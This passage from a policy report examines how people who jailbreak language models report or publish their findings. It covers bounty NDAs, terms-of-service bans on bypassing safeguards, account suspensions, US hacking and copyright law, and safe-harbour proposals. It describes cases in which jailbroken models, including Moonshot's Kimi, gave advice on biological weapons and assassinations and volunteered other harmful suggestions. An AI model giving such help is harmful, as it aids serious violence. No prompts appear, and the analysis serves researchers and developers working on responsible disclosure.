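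### Confidentiality

Anthropic's 2026 terms let participants say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. They also need permission to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers, information about the models or other participants' identities. OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications.

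There is a good case for keeping a jailbreak secret while it still works, because anyone who reads the prompt may be able to use it immediately, and the model's answers could themselves be dangerous. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks gives the lowest discoverability score to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Keeping the questions secret also makes it harder for people to prepare answers that satisfy the rubric without getting past the safeguards.

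These reasons are less convincing once a developer has fixed a jailbreak. A technique that no longer works on Claude could still work on another company's model. Anthropic might cite that risk as a reason for secrecy, but the other company needs to know about the technique, and the NDA prevents the finder from warning it without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic's terms also set no date after which a participant may publish, whereas Project Zero's 90-day deadline limits how long a software flaw stays secret.

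The terms also give Anthropic much more freedom to publish than participants have. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share or publish the data participants submit. Its researchers have used this freedom to describe general classes of attack and how Anthropic responded to them, which helps other developers. But a participant who disagreed with Anthropic's account could not publish the jailbreak as evidence without its permission. Anthropic doesn't require the same secrecy from people who report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through its separate, unpaid channel, so it evidently considers some publication compatible with safety.

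### Participants, subjects and judges

Vetting is a reasonable precaution when a successful jailbreak could give someone instructions for making a weapon. But it may exclude skilled jailbreakers who fill out applications poorly. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their participants represented only some of the people who might attack a model. The NDA may deter others, an objection Moussouris also raised to OpenAI's security bounty.

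The programmes also cover fewer subjects than attackers might be interested in. Anthropic's ongoing programme has narrowed from CBRN weapons and cybersecurity to biology alone, and OpenAI's private programme also covers only biological risks, so a universal jailbreak that produced detailed help with fraud would earn nothing under either. Companies can defend this choice because a biological attack could be exceptionally severe and each subject requires specialist questions and graders. Yet the safeguards for biology may be much stronger than those for other subjects, as Davies found with one model.

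Anthropic decides which answers are harmful enough to earn a reward according to its "sole criteria and discretion". Using fixed questions and rubrics makes these decisions more consistent than judging case by case, and helps Anthropic compare successive systems, but the decisions can still be wrong. In the first test, many high-scoring answers contained the rubric's key terms but no usable procedure, so Anthropic believes the scores exaggerated the harm. In the public challenge, the automated grader refused to assess about 1 per cent of submissions. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. It also re-graded the work of the two participants who had passed level seven but not level eight.

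When a developer rejects a jailbreak claim after a private review, outsiders have less evidence for judging that decision. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may well have been right, but it had an interest in that conclusion. An independent expert could review disputed cases under the same confidentiality rules, but neither Anthropic's March 2026 rules nor OpenAI's July 2026 announcement provides for this.

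## Permission to test: account bans, legal risk and safe harbour

Anthropic gives participants in its private bounty permission to attack the model, provided they use their free copy only for "authorized red-teaming activities" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Most other people who look for jailbreaks use an ordinary account, under terms that forbid them to bypass the safeguards. The developer can close that account and might, in theory, sue. Researchers excluded from a bounty can therefore face these risks as well as missing the reward.

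### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January, individual users may not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The ban has no exception for research, and OpenAI's agreement with business customers contains the same ban. The individual terms also prohibit extracting output by automated means. This makes it harder to show that a jailbreak is universal, because the finder has to run it on many questions and would normally use a script.

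Google and Anthropic have comparable rules, according to two papers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five AI companies as of November 2025. All five banned platform abuse, which often included breaching guardrails and getting round a ban. Anthropic's terms were the most detailed. Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy had only a few broad clauses, and it was unclear which of Google's several sets of terms applied to Gemini. Davidson and colleagues conclude that such terms rule out independent research on breaching guardrails, which they consider critically important. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion about OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other developers.

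On its disclosure page, OpenAI welcomes "hackers acting in good faith" and refers them to the rules of its bug bounty, so a researcher's permission depends on that programme's safe harbour. GitHub, for example, treats research that is consistent with its bounty policy as "authorized" under US anti-hacking and copyright law, and gives it a limited exemption from the site's other rules. If a policy like this puts jailbreaks out of scope, someone who finds one can't count on the authorization or the exemption.

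The safe harbour on OpenAI's older Bugcrowd page covers model issues. However, OpenAI's Terms of Use state that they replace other agreements about its services, apart from service-specific terms, and they contain no waiver for bounty research. A finder could reasonably argue that OpenAI gave permission on one page and can't punish people for relying on it. An express waiver of the ban on bypassing safeguards would make that argument unnecessary.

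### Suspended accounts

OpenAI may suspend or close an account if it decides that the user has breached its terms or that the use could cause risk or harm to anyone. Its *Usage Policies* warn that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access. They can appeal to its support team, but OpenAI doesn't refund subscriptions unless the law requires it. As far as the law allows, it also limits its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, so someone who wrongly lost an account could recover very little.

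Longpre and colleagues know of researchers who lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product copied existing images. The artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

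That artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's authors. The authors withhold details of most other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity and don't say how many there were. They also report that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how likely someone testing a chatbot today is to be suspended.

Even a small risk may change what researchers do, because many need the same account for other work. In informal discussions, colleagues told Longpre et al. that researchers waited to see whether others got into trouble, chose milder subjects or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. These accounts leave out people whom the risk deterred altogether.

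Many researchers instead studied Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking an account ban. This is safer for researchers, but it draws effort away from hosted models, which developers can still fix after release.

### The US anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access, and many violations are also crimes. Longpre and colleagues think a developer could use it to sue someone for accessing a model in an unintended way, but acknowledge that applying the law to attacks on AI models is complicated. A jailbreaker with a valid account could argue that he only entered text, as the product allows, and the developer could reply that its terms limited what he was allowed to enter.

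When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to have the lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large company that had sued first, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who reported a jailbreak privately.

In 2022, the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) for good-faith security research. It defines this as testing, investigating or correcting a "security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety.

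Whether this protects a jailbreaker depends on whether a jailbreak is a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues deliberately widen the department's definition to include any behaviour that a usage policy disallows, which suggests they did not think the original clearly went that far. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's 2026 safe harbour for AI research as an attempt to offer "similar protections" to people who study AI safety. A developer that excludes jailbreaks because they aren't security vulnerabilities makes it harder for a finder to rely on the department's policy. OpenAI calls jailbreaks "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which would help the finder's case.

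The policy also applies only to prosecutors, so it doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department could change it. Longpre and colleagues think only legislation could guarantee protection from prosecution. They also point out that generating certain content, particularly with image and video models, is illegal in some places whatever the purpose. A developer can't give anyone permission to break those laws.

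### Copyright law and the exemption refused in 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In the round that ended in October 2024, one petitioner asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. A group of academics and the Hacking Policy Council, among others, asked the Office to broaden the exemption to cover research on AI "trustworthiness", including harmful outputs. NTIA, the federal agency that the Office must consult, supported enabling such research.

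The head of the Office, the Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the exemption, largely because researchers probably did not need it. In U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that their use of any copyrighted software was likely to be lawful. But she found that section 1201 was not what prevented their research, and considered three kinds of barrier in turn:

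- **Accounts.** A login system does control access, and breaking into one could violate section 1201. But most district courts that have considered the matter have held that someone who uses valid login details has not circumvented anything, even if the use was unauthorised. Opening a new account after a ban would therefore probably not violate this law. The Register added that she was not approving of the practice.
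- **Rate limits.** These restrict how many requests a user can send in a given time. Researchers who slow down their requests are complying with the limit, not disabling it.
- **Safeguards against harmful output.** Section 1201 protects a measure only if people normally have to supply information or go through some process, such as entering a password, to gain access to a work. Refusal training and filters don't work like this, because they let through a nearly infinite variety of prompts. The Register also found no evidence that systems process jailbreak prompts differently from other prompts, so a jailbreak may defeat the purpose of a safeguard without disabling it.

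Two opponents of the exemption, both organisations concerned with copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, had made a similar point. They argued that bypassing a chatbot's guardrails gives a person no more access to the copyrighted software than they had before. They meant this as a reason to reject the request, but it would also be a good defence for a researcher if a developer sued.

The Register of Copyrights concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own services. She cited Longpre and colleagues, who had stated that legal safe harbours do not prevent account suspensions. An exemption from copyright law would not have required OpenAI to restore a suspended account.

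The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted the recommendation. The U.S. Copyright Office's final rule, published on 28 October 2024, includes her statement that section 1201 is "ill-suited" to fundamental policy questions about new technologies. She urged Congress to consider those questions. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

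Researchers therefore did not get the exemption, but they did get an official opinion that they probably don't need it for jailbreak prompts. The opinion is less secure than an exemption because the Register repeatedly noted that she had little evidence, and a court could disagree with her. Her analysis also covered only hosted services, and it doesn't affect lawsuits for hacking or breach of contract. Exemptions renewed in that round last until October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Proceedings Under Section 1201 of Title 17*, so supporters may be able to request the exemption again in the next round.

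### Legal and technical safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. In early 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had bug bounties, but their safe harbours were mostly limited to traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear.

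Researchers also had little information about how companies enforced their rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and Longpre and colleagues could find an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

They propose that companies make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue over good-faith research. The company would treat such research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms of use that prohibit it. If someone else sued, the company would make clear that the researcher had acted in good faith. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to protect researchers' access. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal with a transparent review, and restore accounts it had wrongly suspended.

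A researcher needs a company to promise both that it won't sue and that it won't close their account. With only the first promise, the company could still end a project by closing the account, and with only the second, it could still sue once the research is published. The two promises would cover research into any model behaviour that the usage policy disallows, including harmful answers, so they would protect jailbreak research even if the company paid no bounty for it.

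In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or disrupting systems, and leave other people's data alone. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if releasing them would break the law.

### Whether a safe harbour would protect misuse

Developers have good reason to worry that criminals would call themselves researchers. Someone who wants help with a weapon sends much the same requests as someone testing whether the model will give it, and OpenAI can't tell them apart from the prompt alone. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two at a reasonable cost is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbour.

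One proposal is to judge good faith afterwards, by what the researcher did. Researchers would keep legal protection only if they obeyed the law and followed the disclosure rules, and they would have to be able to justify their actions in court. Misuse would therefore remain as risky as before.

This works well for lawsuits, since a court has time to examine the evidence. It works less well for account bans, because a developer suspends an account partly to stop the person from getting more harmful answers. If the person turns out to have been lying, acting later doesn't take back the answers they already have. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer would be sensible to suspend the account first and then review the case quickly.

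An appeals process would then have to identify the real researchers. A prompt, detailed report is useful evidence, because a criminal who sent one as cover would give the developer the jailbreak and a chance to block it. It isn't conclusive, since the criminal might already have everything he wanted. Longpre and colleagues would prefer independent reviewers to hear these appeals, because a company may be reluctant to restore the account of someone who has embarrassed it.

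Another solution is for universities, government bodies or nonprofits to vet researchers in advance and give them access through traceable keys. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse of its keys. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out their critics.

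Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms that would explicitly permit genuine research with appropriate ethical oversight. This would suit academics, whose universities already review their projects, but it could exclude the independent hackers who find many jailbreaks, unless another body agreed to supervise them.

### What has changed since 2024

The idea soon reached US policymakers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented it as a policy proposal in June 2024. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the original paper, recommends making a safe harbour a top priority. So far, any such promises from companies have been voluntary.

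HackerOne (2026) published a standard agreement, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it and grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service. The company also agrees to support researchers if a third party pursues a claim over that research. These commitments closely resemble the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The exemptions might also protect researchers' accounts, but HackerOne's announcement contains no specific promise about suspensions or appeals.

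The wording of HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, is well suited to jailbreaks because it lists "safety bypasses" among the things researchers may test. The guide also advises companies against deciding alone whether someone acted in good faith and against withdrawing protection retroactively after a disagreement. These recommendations address the sole discretion that Anthropic and Meta claimed in 2024.

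Companies must opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older one for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Opting in does not change a programme's scope, so a company could promise not to sue jailbreakers and still refuse to pay them. The protection covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a business that builds a support bot on another company's model may be unable to authorise attacks on the model itself.

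HackerOne's framework is available only to its customers. OpenAI opened its public bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform, and Google has its own reporting system, though either company could make a similar promise. Anthropic is a HackerOne customer, but HackerOne did not name it as an adopter in its announcement. HackerOne sells AI testing, so it benefits when companies invite more testing.

Some developers run programmes that give researchers free credits or deeper access to a model, such as Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program. Longpre and colleagues found that companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers believed personal contacts at OpenAI improved their chances. OpenAI also requires people to get its approval before using its products for national security purposes, but Davidson and colleagues could find no direct link for requesting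 it. This could affect security researchers with military funding.

European law gives outside testers little direct help. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to describe their internal and external adversarial testing, but it doesn't give uninvited outsiders permission to run such tests. Davidson and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's online safety law provide for access to data from online platforms, but say it is unclear whether these rules cover language models. Even if they did, access to data would not necessarily include permission to bypass safeguards.

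### What the finder in case B risks

The finder in case B, who has one prompt that unlocks detailed harmful help across many questions, would be safest applying to a private programme before testing anything. If OpenAI or Anthropic accepted the application, the finder could test with permission but would have to keep the results confidential. This works only for someone who plans ahead and has a jailbreak that produces answers about biology.

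Suppose instead that the finder discovers the prompt on an ordinary ChatGPT account. The first success breaches OpenAI's terms, and the finder still doesn't know whether the prompt works on other questions. Trying it on 50 questions, five times each, would take 250 requests that look like an attack. Sending them with a script would probably also break the rule against automated extraction. OpenAI's monitoring might flag the account before the finder had enough evidence for a convincing report.

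Stopping after one answer would reduce that risk, but staff might dismiss the prompt as a narrow jailbreak. A reasonable compromise is to report the first result immediately and ask for written permission to continue, which would also create a dated record of good faith. The finder should keep the harmful answers private and redact them in the report unless OpenAI provides a secure way to send them.

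A jailbreak report is an admission that the finder broke the provider's terms. A finder reporting to OpenAI could cite the safe harbour on the older Bugcrowd page. Google's and Anthropic's rules offer less to rely on because they don't make clear whether the finder is protected. Someone who sends Google in-product feedback may do so from the account they used to break the rules.

A lawsuit seems unlikely if the finder reports privately and harms nobody. Section 1201 probably doesn't apply, and a developer that sued a cooperative finder would discourage other people from reporting. An account suspension is more likely. The finder could appeal, but in the meantime couldn't check whether OpenAI's fix worked. Opening another account to check probably wouldn't violate section 1201, but it could look like ban evasion and make the appeal harder to win.

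## Publishing a jailbreak instead of reporting it privately

A finder who distrusts a developer's private reporting channel, or gets no answer from it, can publish the jailbreak instead. This doesn't require anyone to accept a report, but people who want to misuse the jailbreak may learn about it at the same time as the developer. The harm depends largely on how much the finder publishes and whether the developer has had a chance to respond.

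### Full, delayed and partial publication

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, usually chooses full disclosure and posts a working prompt immediately. The developer then has to find a fix for a jailbreak that attackers may be able to use just by copying the prompt.

In delayed publication, the finder warns the developer before publishing. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, an early paper on generating jailbreaks automatically. They developed their attacks on open models and found that many also worked on hosted ones, including ChatGPT. They told the companies hosting these models and cautioned readers that some of the paper's examples might stop working as a result. They released the method in full, arguing that any determined team could have discovered it. The warning gave developers time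 to block the examples, but the method could produce new ones, and the researchers were unsure whether anyone could fix the underlying weakness.

In partial publication, the finder announces the jailbreak but withholds the method. The finder might name the model, the harmful topics involved and the success rate, much as Project Zero now names an affected product before it releases technical details.

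On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced a jailbreak he claimed was universal but withheld the technique. This kept it from people who would have copied it, but developers can't fix a jailbreak they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether it works on every model, a few or none. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic could at least examine the outputs and dispute them.

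A finder who withholds a technique can still prove later that he had it on a given date. He writes a description of it, publishes a cryptographic hash of that description (a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text), and releases the description when it is safe. To show that the technique works, he would have to let someone else test it.

### Deadlines when no complete fix exists

Project Zero's 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that publication is fairly safe after a patch, because the details then mostly endanger people who haven't updated. Publishing a jailbreak may never become that safe, because retraining a classifier often makes a technique less reliable without stopping it.

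If retraining cut a prompt's success rate from 90 per cent to 5 per cent, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could reasonably call this a large improvement, but publishing the prompt would still help an attacker who needs only one answer.

How long to delay publication also depends on where the model runs. A developer updates a hosted model on its own servers, so users don't need extra time to install the fix. With an open-weight model, no delay can ensure that every copy is fixed, because people can keep using old copies indefinitely.

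A deadline can still be useful if it triggers a test instead of automatic publication. The finder and the developer could agree on a set of harmful questions, rerun the jailbreak prompt on them after 90 days, and publish the method only if its success rate had fallen below a level they chose in advance. If the developer had done nothing, the finder could publish the result without the method.

The deadline would also be more credible if the finder threatened to publish the success rate and the dates of the unanswered emails instead of the prompt. A developer may not believe a threat to publish a prompt that gets a model to help with biological weapons, since a responsible finder probably wouldn't carry it out.

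Project Zero's rule is to publish at once when a vendor declines a report. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic put jailbreaks out of scope for their bug bounties, but that alone doesn't make the rule apply, because all three still invite reports by other routes. The rule fits better when a developer has read a particular report and decided not to fix the jailbreak. Even then, publishing the method could do serious harm if the developer decided wrongly.

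### Mindgard, Moonshot and Cursor

In July 2026, the AI security company Mindgard jailbroke two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. The models gave advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. They also made unprompted suggestions on other harmful subjects. Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, then published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. Mindgard says Moonshot contacted it only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September.

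Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny and was discussing the findings with Mindgard, and it began an internal review. In an email to Mindgard, it said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. This may be true, but it doesn't address the report, because a model could refuse 99 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests and almost none that use a jailbreak. The refusal rate against Mindgard's technique would be more useful.

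Mindgard's evidence was also incomplete. The researchers showed that the safeguards had failed, but Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that they did not establish whether the models' advice would work. They therefore did not show how much an attacker would gain.

Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code on the computing resources connected to it and reach the internet, perhaps to launch cyberattacks. That might count as a conventional security flaw if the code reached systems the user had no right to use. It would be less serious if the code stayed in a sandbox that Moonshot had provided for running code.

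Kimi is an open-weight model, so a longer delay could only have helped Moonshot protect the version it hosts. Mindgard had emailed Moonshot twice without a reply, so it had little reason to expect the company to add that protection.

Mindgard waited 211 days before publishing a flaw in Cursor, a programming tool with AI features. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026) describes how Cursor on Windows automatically ran a malicious program that an attacker had placed in a project. The flaw involved no jailbreak or prompt injection. Mindgard reported it on 15 December 2025 and published the details on 14 July 2026, when the latest version it had tested was still vulnerable.

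According to Mindgard, Cursor did not acknowledge the first report. After Mindgard publicly asked for a security contact, Cursor's head of security blamed a failure in the company's automation and invited Mindgard into its private bug bounty. The report was then closed as out of scope. When Mindgard objected, HackerOne reopened it, reproduced the flaw and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard's requests for updates then went unanswered.

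When Mindgard published the flaw, it told administrators how to block the malicious program and advised other users to open untrusted projects only in an isolated environment, so the likely victims could protect themselves. But the likely victims of a Kimi jailbreak may never have used the product, and reading about the jailbreak wouldn't help them protect themselves.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard of 29 July 2026, which ranks four leading models by the cost of jailbreaking them, is an example of partial publication. The lowest cost was $24, for getting Grok 4.5 to help with cyberattacks. The accompanying technical report includes excerpts from real jailbreaks, but FAR.AI withheld some attacks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

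The ranking shows attackers which model is easiest to jailbreak, but they could learn much the same by trying several models, and some of the successful jailbreaks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. Customers and government officials would find it much harder to compare models themselves, because developers have usually described their safeguards in their own terms and compared each model with its predecessor. A buyer could therefore learn that a model had improved without learning whether a competitor's was safer.

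FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. Other developers already use all the defences it requires, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could make the standard a condition of public contracts. A model that meets it could still be unsafe. FAR.AI's cost estimates assume an attacker who makes little effort, and an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models.

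The announcement doesn't mention whether FAR.AI warned the four developers first, though it has worked privately with developers before. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that the group found critical vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce the risks. Such private work can fix a particular weakness, while a public ranking can show which companies lack defences that their competitors already use.

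### Transluce's policy

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written rules for deciding when to warn a developer. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (version 1.0, 27 August 2026) treats security vulnerabilities differently from what Transluce calls behavioural flaws.

Transluce defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible weakness that is widely considered undesirable, could meaningfully help malicious actors cause concrete harm in the near term, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. The category includes a "small minority of safeguard weaknesses", such as universal jailbreaks and serious weaknesses related to offensive cyber or biological capabilities.

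For these vulnerabilities, Transluce generally tells the developer before the public. If the affected system is publicly available, it generally publishes within 60 days of notifying the developer. It may wait longer if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the weakness could affect other systems, Transluce may also share the details with those systems' developers and with platforms that host the affected model.

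Behavioural flaws include most problems with models' behaviour and safeguards, such as deception, manipulation and hate speech. For these, Transluce makes two decisions case by case: whether to disclose information about the flaw, and whether to give the developer and any hosting platforms advance notice before disclosing it publicly. It therefore promises neither publication nor a warning, and the 60-day limit does not apply. The policy lists three factors that Transluce will consider, among others:

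- whether a reasonable and specific fix is feasible, or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem;
- whether the developer is likely to fix the flaw within a reasonable period of advance notice;
- whether keeping the flaw private during that period would help or harm public safety, given that publicity might help consumers choose safer products without giving malicious actors much help.

A narrow jailbreak would usually count as a behavioural flaw unless it gave serious help with something like a biological attack. OpenAI cites the lack of a discrete fix as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from its bounty. Under Transluce's policy, the same fact could lead to earlier publication, because there would be less reason to warn the developer first if nobody knew how to fix the flaw.

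Transluce's policy is less clear about a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix, especially in an open-weight model. It classifies universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but one without a feasible fix would not meet the third condition. In practice, the policy's exception for dangerous information may matter more. It lets Transluce withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, particularly when nobody could patch the affected system.

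Transluce may also hold back some of its attack prompts to test a developer's fix. A developer that had seen every prompt could block those exact texts without removing the weakness. By testing with unseen prompts, Transluce could tell whether the fix was more general.

Transluce may give no warning to a developer that has retaliated against researchers or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives developers a reason to make their safe harbours clearer, although Transluce doesn't specify whether the protection must cover jailbreaks. If a non-disclosure agreement prevents Transluce from following its own policy, it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows.

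Transluce designed its disclosure policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Transluce, the requirement obliges evaluators to publish and implement a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. A developer can then read an evaluator's rules before testing starts. Someone like Pliny, who works alone, has no comparable obligation.

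### Arguments for publishing

Publishing a jailbreak to pressure a developer makes sense if the developer could reduce the risk, has failed to do so and would act to avoid bad publicity. FAR.AI's results are evidence that developers of hosted models could do this, since every weakness it found already had a known defence. But a developer has failed to reduce the risk only if the finder has given it a fair chance to, so this argument can't justify publishing at once.

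There is some evidence that publicity makes developers pay attention. Moonshot contacted Mindgard only after the BBC's inquiry, and Anthropic reversed its decision on Rehberger's data-theft report after public discussion. By contrast, Barton-Cooper's private report of a universal jailbreak for Grok received only an automated reply. These cases do not show that publicity gets jailbreaks fixed sooner. Security companies such as Mindgard also have their own reason to seek publicity, since it brings them customers.

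Even a strong case for publicly pressuring a developer usually justifies publishing only the finding, not the method. Mindgard could embarrass Moonshot by showing that Kimi had given advice on biological weapons, and it didn't need to tell readers how to repeat the test. If the developer denied that the jailbreak existed, an independent tester could check it.

A second reason to publish is that other developers may be able to use the information. Zou and colleagues found that a jailbreak for one model may work on others, and companies can't prepare for a technique they don't know about. Published jailbreaks can also help developers that never receive a report. Anthropic, for example, trains its classifiers partly on imitations of known jailbreaks. This argument applies to methods that work on many models, particularly when small developers and businesses running open-weight models need to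 know about them. When only a few large companies are at risk, the finder can tell them privately.

The argument also assumes that developers will use what they learn before attackers do. FAR.AI's results cast doubt on this, because two of the four leading models were vulnerable to kinds of attack the industry already knew how to resist. More publication wouldn't have helped those developers much unless it had also pressured them.

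Publication can also inform people who buy, regulate or rely on AI models. A single screenshot informs them poorly because it doesn't show how often the jailbreak works or whether competing models resist it better. Repeated tests of several models under the same conditions are much more useful, and evaluators can publish the results without the jailbreak prompts.

### Arguments against publishing

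The main objection to publishing a working prompt is that someone will use it immediately. This can cause serious harm only if the prompt still works, readers can use it without much skill, and it unblocks something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. If attackers already have the technique, keeping it secret doesn't protect anyone.

All these premises can be true of a universal jailbreak for a well-protected hosted model. An expert may have needed 100 hours to find it, so criminals are less likely to have found it themselves. Once it is public, they may only need to copy it. Unlike most of the bugs that Project Zero publishes, a jailbreak may work on its own, although the attacker would still have to carry out what the model described.

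The objection to publishing a jailbreak is much weaker when the prompt produces only harmless or easily found answers. It is also weaker for Grok 4.5 than for Claude Fable 5, since anyone with FAR.AI's tools and $24 could expect to find a cyber jailbreak for Grok. With open-weight models, skilled attackers can remove the safeguards themselves, so withholding a prompt mainly keeps it from less skilled people and from users of the hosted version.

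The other objection is that people will imitate a published method even after the developer has blocked the original. For this to work, readers must be able to learn something general from the example, and their variations must get past the fix. Both happened when FAR.AI's toolkit broke the two weakest models with recombined parts of known jailbreaks.

The same toolkit failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so imitation is less dangerous when a developer has defended against the whole class of attack. A finder therefore has good reason to keep a new class of jailbreak secret for longer than a new example of a familiar one. For a new class, the finder should ask whether the developer has blocked variations as well as the original prompt.

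### Cases A and B

The finder in case A, who got a chatbot to be rude, can publish the prompt immediately. Rude answers don't give anyone a dangerous capability, and other people may find the example informative or funny. Warning the developer would be polite, but delaying publication would protect almost no one.

If one prompt gets a model to give detailed harmful answers to many questions, the person who finds it should tell the developer before publishing. They should also leave the harmful answers out of any publication, since those could be dangerous even after the prompt stops working. If the prompt also works on other companies' models, the finder should tell those companies too, either directly or through a coordinating body.

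If 60 days pass without a useful reply, the finder in case B could publish the model's name, the subjects affected, the success rate and the dates of the reports. This would pressure the developer and warn its customers while keeping the prompt private. If the developer responds, the finder could publish the method once repeated tests show that the prompt and its variations no longer work. For an open-weight model, the finder may have to withhold the method for as long as people keep using the vulnerable version.

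## Shared reporting channels and third-party programmes

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but each developer accepts reports only about its own products. In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, published a note titled *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. According to the note, the first jailbreak worked on eight companies' chatbots with almost identical wording, and the second worked on seven.

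Someone who wants to warn five developers about the same flaw has to send five reports, each under different rules. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form had four compulsory fields, while CISA's had up to 20. The forms also used different categories for flaws, so a finder couldn't simply copy answers from one to another. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports.

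Longpre and colleagues found that many of the flaw researchers they spoke to did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and that AI researchers were less likely than software-security experts to know about coordinators such as CERT/CC. They also found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. A researcher who reports a flaw to only one company may therefore leave the others unaware of it.

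### A standard report and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, and a centre that passes each report to everyone affected.

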